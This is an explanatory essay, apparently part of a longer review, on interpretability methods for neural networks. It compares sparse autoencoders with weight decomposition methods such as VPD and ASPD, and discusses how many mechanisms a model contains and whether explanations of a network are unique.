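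Where the model's size is public, all of these dictionaries have far fewer latents than their models have parameters. Even a million latents for the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters, is only about one latent for every 260 parameters. But a dictionary can contain more numbers than its model. Each latent in *Qwen-Scope* needs one vector to read with and one to write with, and for Qwen3-1.7B each vector has 2,048 numbers. With 32,768 latents in each of 28 layers, the total is about 3.8 billion numbers, more than twice as many as the model has.

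### One feature, several latents

A larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text. In a larger SAE, separate latents respond to letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

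Larger dictionaries also find new features. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an earlier study doubled the size of a dictionary and found that about a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. If the dictionary grew from 10,000 latents to 20,000, for example, about 6,700 would represent new concepts, and the other 13,300 would divide up concepts the smaller dictionary already covered.

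The penalty on active latents encourages this. Suppose a layer represents one of ten colours and one of ten shapes on each input, and every colour and shape has its own direction. A dictionary with 20 latents can describe any input using two active latents. A dictionary with 100 latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although the layer has only 20 features.

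*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* found evidence of such combinations in real models. Some latents in a larger SAE combined several latents from a smaller one. A second SAE, trained on the first one's dictionary directions, also split many of those directions into simpler parts. So there may be no dictionary size at which the latents match the model's own features one to one.

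A split can also damage the original latent. A latent for punctuation may stay off at question marks because a more specific latent already covers them, so "punctuation" no longer quite describes it. He and colleagues suspect that problems of this kind explain why, on the outputs of attention layers, their dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those of 16,000 with the same number of latents active.

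Sparsity can also make a count too low. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty leads these transcoders to miss features in the middle layers. A latent that writes directly to many later layers can bypass an intermediate step, so a two-step computation may look like a single step.

High scores on the usual tests do not show that a dictionary has the right number of latents. Shi and colleagues cite work in which researchers forced the directions in SAEs to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

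### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for components in the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues ask that the components meet four requirements:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- Only a few of them matter for any one input.
- The rest can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each component is simple, which rules out counting the whole network as one.

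The first two requirements would allow almost any count. An analyst could invent one component per training input that reproduces the network's output on that input alone, and add one leftover component to make the sum come out right. Each input would then need only one component, and the total would be the number of training inputs plus one. Such a decomposition is a lookup table, and the analyst could build it without looking inside the network.

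The third requirement rules this out. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 1, whatever the language of the text. An analyst proposes splitting the weight into a component of 1 for English texts, a component of 1 for French texts, and a leftover of −1. The three add up to 1, and the English component alone gives the right output on an English text. But adding the French component to the English one doubles the output, and adding only the leftover makes it zero. The split therefore fails the third requirement, and the weight counts as one component.

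Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in 2025. Each APD component contains as many numbers as the network has weights, and the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. APD works for toy networks, such as the 50-neuron network trained to compute 100 ReLU functions, but it takes too much memory for larger ones. For a model with 67 million parameters, a thousand components would contain 67 billion numbers.

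Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from later in 2025, saves memory by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, uvᵀ. Each one measures how much of the direction v is in its input and outputs that amount of u. SPD also trains a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). SPD then scales down the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and checks that the model's output stays the same.

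Random tests rarely find the most harmful combination, so adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2026, also searches for it deliberately. VPD adds a penalty on subcomponents that matter for many inputs, because being rank-one is not enough to make a subcomponent simple. If two mechanisms write to the same direction u, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ,

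which is again rank-one, so the method could count them as one. In a toy construction that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, layers of 21 neurons run 64 circuits, and groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons. Without the extra penalty, a decomposition could merge each group and count eight mechanisms where the designer had put 64.

### Ten thousand subcomponents in a small language model

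Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28.3 million weights, and left out the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. The table shows how many subcomponents the method had available in each layer and how many it used.

| Layer | Available | In use | Active on an average token |
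|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

To test whether the number of subcomponents available affected the number used, they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many. The number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. These figures are lower than 9,972 because they count only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, a stricter test than the one used for the table. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same levelling off with VPD or SPD in toy networks and in a smaller language model.

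This is the best evidence so far that a component count can reflect the model and not just the dictionary's size, although the choice of threshold still changes the total by about a third.

Each subcomponent in use consists of two vectors that together contain more than a thousand numbers. In an attention matrix, both vectors have 768 numbers, for a total of 1,536. In an MLP matrix, one has 768 and the other 3,072, for a total of 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28.3 million weights in the matrices. The estimate is more exact for layer 1, where 386 subcomponents belong to attention matrices and 462 to MLP matrices. These contain about 2.4 million numbers, about a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights.

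Part of this saving comes from leaving out what doesn't matter for the model's output on ordinary text. The query matrix in layer 1, which helps determine what a token attends to, has only 15 subcomponents in use. Each is a rank-one matrix, and it takes 768 of those to reproduce a typical 768 × 768 matrix. The rest of the query matrix sits in unused subcomponents and in a leftover component that VPD always treats as removable. VPD can use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, which would make sense if the matrix computed in superposition. But the six matrices of a layer have a combined rank of up to 4,608, and no layer has that many subcomponents in use, although a single matrix may still have more in use than its rank.

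### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

The table shows how the model's prediction error changes when some of the subcomponents are off. The last column gives the fraction of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same error.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82% |
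| The important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important ones, about 205 per token | 2.94 | 12% |

So the 205 subcomponents per token reproduce a noticeably weaker model. Judged by training compute, this is comparable to the result for GPT-4, where replacing a single layer with an SAE of 16 million latents reduced performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues note that such comparisons between different models are rough. On their own model, they found that VPD had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active components when each method used its standard training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

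The requirement that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination is only partly met. Bushnaq and colleagues used a search algorithm to turn these subcomponents down in whatever way changed the model's predictions most. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. The predictions after 320 steps were far worse than those of a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would score at most 10.8.

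Even a correct decomposition should fail to some degree under such a search. In a network that computes in superposition, unused circuits produce small errors that mostly cancel. An adversary can remove only the circuits whose errors point one way, so that the remaining errors add up. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a good decomposition should be, but they think theirs should be more robust than it is.

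The number of subcomponents that a single behaviour seems to involve also depends on how strict the test is. In one case study, the model had to predict the closing bracket in a formula like ⟨u, v⟩. A set of only 14 subcomponents could make this prediction with all the others turned off, but it failed completely under adversarial removal. For a similar prediction one step earlier in the formula, a set chosen to withstand adversarial removal had 162 subcomponents.

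### From subcomponents to mechanisms

The 9,972 subcomponents are the smallest pieces of the decomposition. A mechanism that spans several matrices needs at least one subcomponent in each, so the number of complete mechanisms could be much lower. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a procedure for grouping subcomponents that are important on the same tokens, but they did not carefully tune the setting that controls whether it produces many simple groups or fewer complicated ones. The procedure also misses groups whose members act on different tokens, as the parts of an attention mechanism often do.

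It is hard to decide which subcomponents belong to the same mechanism. In one MLP matrix, for example, at least six subcomponents respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They could be versions of one mechanism or separate mechanisms with slightly different jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one of them by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. This worked, although ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The experiment shows that this subcomponent can control the prediction, but not what the others contribute.

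The architecture's own units don't give a better count. The model has six attention heads per layer, and one head in layer 1 mostly attends to the previous token. In VPD's decomposition, a single pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour in several heads. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated most of the attention to recent tokens across these heads. Counting heads would therefore count this mechanism several times.

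Other subcomponents may contain more than one mechanism. Some took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the subcomponent's reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. The frequency penalty is supposed to separate these computations, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

### Twenty-four thousand components in one matrix

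Cao and colleagues introduced Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD) in September 2026. It decomposes a weight matrix into rank-one components, each linked to one feature in the activations. An encoder like that of an SAE determines which features are active, and each active feature turns on its component. ASPD is trained so that the features reconstruct the activations and the active components together reproduce the matrix's output.

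The number of weight components thus equals the number of features in the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. For an MLP matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues chose 24,576. This matrix connects 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, so its rank is at most 768, and the number of components is 32 times that limit. The matrix has 2.36 million weights, so there are only about 1% as many components as weights. But each component consists of 3,840 numbers, so together the components contain 94 million numbers, 40 times as many as the matrix.

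In another experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 6,144 components for each and 442,368 in total. The first-layer matrix now had a quarter as many components as before, although its weights had not changed.

ASPD leaves out two of VPD's training objectives: that the components add up to the weights, and that unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested both and found mixed or negative effects on their quality measures. Without the second, however, ASPD lacks the safeguard that keeps VPD from splitting one mechanism into many.

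By those quality measures, ASPD did better than VPD. In one test, a language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one text from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Decomposed matrix | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first-layer MLP | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 MLP | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B, layer 17 attention | 57% | 22% |

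ASPD's components were also more useful for editing. When Cao and colleagues removed the components most closely tied to a chosen feature in the Qwen model, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. The figure for VPD was 0.9, slightly worse than random. VPD may be at a disadvantage because it learns partly from the model's final output, which is many layers away from the matrices tested. Giving VPD the same local training signal as ASPD raised its scores on the odd-one-out test, but only to 43%, 25% and 24%.

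A method can find clear, editable components and still find too many or too few of them. In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found a component for "a token that follows a name", but they had hoped for one as specific as "the token after John". They also found several components that behaved alike and were only partly understood.

### Component counts and the bit limit

The bit limit applies only to independently chosen components. If a designer could set all 3,840 numbers of each component freely, at the same precision as the weights, the first-layer matrix of GPT-2 small could hold at most 614 components. Cao and colleagues' 24,576 components therefore can't all be independent in this sense.

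The components could be independent in a weaker sense. Suppose the reading and writing directions come from two fixed lists of 24,576 features, and each component only links a feature in one list to a feature in the other. Specifying a link takes about 29 bits, so all 24,576 links take about 717,000 bits, or 0.3 bits per weight. Language models can store several times that much. The weights could therefore specify 24,576 simple links, but not 24,576 components chosen in full detail. The decomposition alone doesn't show which description is right.

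VPD's much lower count leaves a similar uncertainty. The 9,972 subcomponents in use amount to one for every 2,800 weights, but the model may contain more than 9,972 independent choices. At 2 bits per weight, the decomposed matrices could store 1.1 million facts of 50 bits each, over a hundred per subcomponent. If many facts share one lookup procedure, they can also share the subcomponents that carry it out.

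VPD's count is also likely to miss rare mechanisms. A circuit that the model uses only once in ten million tokens falls below the threshold of one use per million, and removing it hardly affects the average loss. Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, and part of that increase could come from leaving out many such circuits.

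## Choosing activations or weights as the units of interpretation

Researchers can explain a trained network by describing its activations with a dictionary of directions or by dividing its weights into components. The limits on capacity seem to favour weights. A layer can compute more features than it has neurons. A complete dictionary then needs more directions than activation space has dimensions, so some must overlap. Independently chosen mechanisms do not outnumber the parameters unless the mechanisms are very small. Weight space therefore has enough dimensions for the mechanisms to be linearly independent components that add up exactly to the network's weights.

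Linear independence would be convenient because a weighted sum of linearly independent components has only one set of coefficients. In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, infinitely many combinations of the five directions give the same activations, so a researcher has to assume that only a few features are active. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing each step of a model's training as a change to its components, which would be much clearer if the coefficients were unique.

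But the capacity argument shows only that weight space has room for such components, not that a trained network has them or that a researcher could recognise them.

### Many ways to divide the same matrix

Bushnaq and Mendel's claim of "no superposition in parameter space" limits the number of independent mechanisms, but it does not determine a unique set of components. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, x₁ and x₂, unchanged. Its weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and there are at least two ways to split it into rank-one components.

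| Split | Rows of component A | Rows of component B |
|---|---|---|
| By number | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) |
| By sum and difference | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | (½, −½) and (−½, ½) |

In both splits, the components are linearly independent and add up to the original matrix. The weights alone give no reason to prefer one split to the other, but the inputs may. If only one of the two numbers is nonzero in each input, splitting by number requires one component per input, while splitting by sum and difference requires both. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, splitting by sum and difference requires one component per input, and splitting by number requires both. If the numbers vary freely, both splits usually require two components, as do infinitely many others.

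The idea that mechanisms combine linearly in the weights is also an assumption. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Olah and others question it.

Decomposing the weights doesn't get rid of overlapping directions either. A D × D matrix has D² entries, so up to D² rank-one matrices can be linearly independent. Each reads from a single direction in a D-dimensional space. If a decomposition uses more than D of these matrices as components, their reading directions can't all be linearly independent, and an input meant to activate one component will often partly activate others.

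This happens in the network that Braun and colleagues trained on 100 inputs with 50 neurons. The matrix leading into the neurons has a rank of at most 50, yet *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that parameter decomposition finds 100 components in it, one for each input. The matrix has 50,000 entries, so it can hold 100 independent components. But Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's neurons mostly serve the 50 or so strongest directions of its target, so finding 100 components does not show that the network computes 100 separate ReLUs.

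### Sixty-four circuits or eight components

A network built from known circuits is a good test of whether a decomposition finds the right number of them. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes such a network, in which exactly one circuit is active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues use a version with 64 circuits and 21 neurons per layer, so each weight matrix has 441 entries.

Eight of the neurons are slots that can each hold one number. Every circuit has its own pair of slots, and 8 × 8 pairs give 64 circuits. Circuit (3, 5), for example, works like this:

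1. The designer places the input in slot 3. Other neurons hold a code for the pair (3, 5).
2. The weights out of slot 3 multiply the number and send a result to every slot.
3. The code for slot 5 adds a huge negative bias to all the other slots, so their ReLUs output zero. Only the result in slot 5 remains.
4. The next layer sends the number from slot 5 back to slot 3 in the same way, and the number continues to bounce between the two slots until the circuit has finished.

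Each circuit has its own weight for each step, and the code for its starting slot can also give it its own bias. The design also works for wider circuits. If the slots have d neurons each and occupy D neurons in total, the network can run D²/d² circuits. It needs another D/d neurons to encode one slot of the pair and about log₂(D/d) to encode the other. For 64 circuits of width 1, the total is 19 neurons, compared with 21 in Bushnaq and colleagues' version.

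The design uses its weights very efficiently. With D = 1,024 and d = 8, it runs 16,384 circuits in layers of 1,159 neurons. Each circuit has 72 weights and biases per layer, so the circuits have about 1.18 million per layer in total, compared with 1.34 million in the large network. Methods that allow several circuits to be active at once need far more weights. The author tested an earlier version, with 1,280 neurons, on single-layer circuits. This is enough to check the design, because each layer's output has the same format as its input.

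In the discussion of the post, one participant noted that the input could also carry a complete description of a circuit, much as a prompt can supply a program, and a general-purpose emulator in the weights would then execute it. With 64 circuits and a fixed code for each, however, the selector contains only six bits, so the weights have to specify what each circuit does.

Eight circuits start in slot 3. In the first matrix, each has a single weight, which leads from slot 3 to a different slot. These eight weights form one column of the matrix, and a matrix with only one nonzero column is rank-one, so a decomposition can treat all eight circuits as one component. Grouping the circuits this way for every starting slot turns 64 circuits into eight components.

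The merged components pass the usual tests. They add up to the same weights, and each input needs only one of them. The other seven read from empty slots, so removing any combination of them changes nothing. Merging the circuits by the slot they write to works equally well, because the unneeded components then write to slots that the negative bias has turned off. So this part of the matrix can be acceptably decomposed in at least three ways, into eight columns, eight rows or 64 single weights, and the 441 dimensions have room for all of them.

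If a researcher wants to list the circuits that a designer could have chosen independently, the right number is 64. This is more than the rank of the matrix, which is at most 21, so a limit of one component per dimension of activation space would have ruled out the right answer.

### A penalty for frequent use

Bushnaq and colleagues' remedy is to penalise components that the network uses often. If a component is fully important on s tokens in a batch and unimportant on the rest, the penalty is proportional to

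s × log₂(1 + s).

This penalty grows slightly faster than s, so one component that is important on 800 tokens adds a larger penalty than eight components together that are important on 100 tokens each. The table applies the formula to a batch of 6,400 tokens in which all 64 circuits are active equally often.

| | Eight merged components | 64 separate components |
|---|---|---|
| Components needed per token | 1 | 1 |
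| Tokens on which each is important | 800 | 100 |
| Total uses of components | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Total frequency penalty | about 61,700 | about 42,600 |

The total number of uses is the same, so minimising this number alone does not favour separating the circuits. But the frequency penalty is about 31% lower for the 64 separate components.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that components used on more tokens need more precise numbers, and therefore longer descriptions. Rounding a component's numbers causes small errors on every token that uses it. If a component is important on eight times as many tokens, keeping the total error the same takes up to three extra bits per number.

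The method's designers found this formula mainly by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice. They suggest starting with the frequency penalty at half the strength of the ordinary penalty on important components, and warn that a weaker frequency penalty tends to produce fewer components, each with several unrelated roles. The ping-pong example shows why some such penalty is necessary, but not how strong it should be for a language model whose circuits nobody knows.

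### Explanations that still work when combined

The opposite mistake is to split components too finely, as in the lookup table with one invented component per training input. Each of those components explains its own input, but the explanations can't be combined.

The requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination prevents this. Suppose one set of components explains the network's output on input x₁ and another explains its output on x₂. Under this requirement, a network containing both sets still gives approximately the right output on each input. A researcher can therefore start with explanations of single inputs and merge them into an explanation of bracket closing, then of punctuation, and eventually perhaps of the whole model.

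The test also detects components that cancel each other out. If two components have equal and opposite effects, removing either one alone has an effect, but removing both has none. A test that removes all the unimportant components at once would miss these pairs.

Even a good decomposition can fail against an unrestricted adversary, so when Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals for every input in a batch. They have in mind practical uses such as removing a model's knowledge of biology, where someone makes one edit and wants the model to behave normally on thousands of unrelated inputs. It matters less if a particular edit happens to fail on one of them.

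### What activations can reveal and what they can hide

Weights show how a network transforms its inputs, but not what the inputs mean. In a reply to a 2025 post, one reader gave the example of a classifier that separates A from B. Even a researcher who understood its weights perfectly couldn't judge whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. Finding this out requires looking at the data and the activations they produce.

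*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by Chughtai and Bushnaq, warns about studying the activations of each layer in isolation. It distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns in a layer, from "features of the model", which the network's later computations use. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, and the model treats them as unrelated. A dictionary trained on the activations may have a separate direction for each segment of the curve, even though the model doesn't use the curve.

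Useful directions can also be hard to find. In another of their examples, ten ReLU neurons approximate x², and the next layer uses only a weighted sum of their outputs, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects it. The activations don't distinguish this direction from the others, so a method that looks for common patterns will probably find other directions. In a layer that runs thousands of such circuits on shared neurons, a dictionary could contain many directions that look meaningful but are by-products of the calculation.

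Several readers thought the title went too far. One argued that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides the model's features differently from the model. A co-author replied that the same could be said of the raw neuron values, and that finding the division the model uses is the whole task. The reader answered that raw neuron values are much harder to interpret, and that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" would still be valuable even without knowing exactly how it combines them. Another reader repeated the x² experiment and recovered the right direction from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each neuron. This supports the post's narrower claim that a researcher needs information about later computation, but it does not show that activations are the wrong things to study.

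Activations can also reveal functions that have no weight component of their own. In the dense network that Newgas trained to compute every pairwise AND, no part of the first matrix is used only for the AND of x₃ and x₇. A decomposition of that matrix might find one component for each of the 100 inputs, which would describe the weights well but leave out the ANDs. We can read the ANDs directly from the activations. If a later layer uses a particular AND, the weights that read it may form a component there.

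### Using activations to choose between decompositions

Since a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, Cao and colleagues argue that researchers should use activations to choose among them. For example, when a matrix passes on two numbers unchanged, the inputs determine which decomposition is more economical.

They tested their joint method, ASPD, by checking whether the information a component writes has the same meaning as the texts that activate it. For each component, they found the feature it affected most in a separately trained sparse autoencoder. A language model then compared example texts for the component and the feature and rated their similarity from 1 to 3. The table shows how much higher these ratings were than the ratings for random pairs.

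| Model | Joint method | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.17 |

In GPT-2 small, researchers could follow information from one weight component to the next. One component in the eighth layer reads features for NBC, Fox and other news organisations, and interacts strongly with another component that writes to features for news in general. A dictionary of activation features alone would show the features before and after this step, but not which weights connect them.

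However, if joint decomposition requires every weight component to match a feature in the activations, any mistakes in the dictionary carry over to the components. A dictionary that treats "red square" as one feature may lead to a "red square" component even if the network processes colour and shape separately. Cao and colleagues' method must reproduce the matrix's output, but this may not prevent such mistakes, because a network's later layers may ignore much of that output.

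The two approaches overlap in practice. VPD decomposes weights, but it trains a network to predict from the model's activations which components matter. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder, usually regarded as an activation method, is a special case of their weight decomposition. The important differences between methods are what the parts must reproduce and which parts must be removable without disrupting that.

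The results of a decomposition also depend on the choice of data. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer language model using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The components reproduced the model's output on these prompts, but removing any of them badly damaged its output on other text. Two prompts produce activations in only a small part of activation space, so nothing constrained how the components behaved elsewhere.

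Their solution was to train on ordinary text at the same time. A catch-all component holds the weights not needed for the target prompts. It stays on for ordinary text, but an adversary can remove any amount of it on the target prompts. The other components must therefore reproduce the model's output on the target prompts by themselves, while training on ordinary text discourages them from interfering elsewhere.

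### Several explanations of one network

Even a complete search of a tiny network may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tested every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in these sub-networks as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total.

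They also tried the reverse approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons whose values correspond to its steps. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000. None of their networks had exactly one interpreted sub-network. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

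Spare capacity may be part of the reason. There are only 16 functions of two on/off inputs, so specifying one takes four bits, while the XOR network has 25 weights and biases. A network that has to fit many tasks into its weights has less room for alternative mechanisms, but a trained language model can contain redundant ones. The tests were also fairly weak, because they removed everything outside a sub-network at once.

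*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of how stronger tests can rule out explanations. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B, so choosing the smallest explanation doesn't settle which is right. A researcher can distinguish the explanations by changing one node at a time. If X is 0 and the researcher sets B to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only A predicts 0. Only the explanation with both nodes passes all such tests.

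Weight decomposition does not automatically solve this problem. If A and B are weight components, a researcher can call A important and B unimportant, because B can be removed as long as A stays on. The opposite choice also works. The requirement about arbitrary removals only prevents the researcher from calling both unimportant. Vigouroux and Sharkey list such redundancy as an unsolved problem for full decompositions and suspect that it may be worse for their targeted method, whose catch-all component can absorb the spare copy.

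Larger models show similar ambiguity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and treats them as different views of the same function. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that the alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so circuits that agree on one test may disagree on others. Ambiguity may also depend on the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

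Whether we need a unique explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that have different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, two explanations of a network could be equally useful for predicting its behaviour. But if someone wants to count the network's mechanisms, an explanation with eight parts and one with 64 can't both give the right number.

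### Monitoring, editing and listing

Activations are usually the better choice for monitoring a concept, because a monitor has to detect whether the concept is present on a particular input, and the weights are the same for every input. Reading one direction also takes little compute. The monitor should still be tested on new kinds of text, because it may have learned a pattern in its training data that the model doesn't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that this can mislead even people who only want to monitor a model.

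A direction that is good for monitoring a feature may be bad for editing it. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding a multiple of (1, 0) to the activations increases the value of the first without changing the second. Reading the first without interference from the second requires the direction (1, −0.75), which is at a right angle to the second feature's direction. A weight component can use different directions for reading and writing.

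Weights are a natural choice for permanently changing a behaviour. Using their improved method on the 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 components for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", about five per matrix. Removing the components specific to one prompt stopped the model from completing it with "np" or "pd", while its predictions on other text hardly changed. They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, and the edited model completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np", including in ordinary code. The decomposition was not trained for this swap, so the result is good evidence that the components carry the two associations.

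These were easy targets because each is a short memorised phrase, and the researchers tried the swap on only two pairs of components. Broader behaviours share more of their components with other behaviours. For CSS, a language for styling web pages, the method found 1,638 components in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. Many were also active on other text, so removing them all would have damaged much more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead removed only components that were rarely active elsewhere, which affected CSS but left other languages largely unchanged.

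Joint decomposition currently looks more promising for editing larger models. When Cao and colleagues used it to remove the components for several chosen features at once in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 11.1 times as concentrated on those features as that of a random edit of the same size. With VPD, the effect was only 0.8 times as concentrated as that of a random edit.

Listing every mechanism is the hardest of these tasks. Decomposing the weights has one advantage here, because the components must add up to the whole network, and whatever the list leaves out remains in the leftover component. Activations are still needed to find out when each component matters and what it does. The list should also be much the same when the researcher repeats the decomposition from a different random starting point.

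So far, different decompositions of the same network often don't produce the same list of components. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite a comparison of full decompositions of the four-layer model, in which the best-matching components had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for their writing directions and 0.51 for their reading directions. Identical directions would have a similarity of 1, and even the best match among several hundred unrelated directions would usually score below 0.2, so these decompositions have a lot in common. For comparison, the reading directions in the two equally valid splits of the matrix that passes on two numbers have a similarity of 0.71.

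Targeted decompositions are more consistent. For the numpy and pandas prompts, two runs on the four-layer model found very similar reading directions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for both prompts together, 69 of the 77 components closely matched components from one or both of the single-prompt decompositions. It is not yet clear whether many such small decompositions could add up to a complete list, because components found on narrow data can differ from those in a full decomposition.
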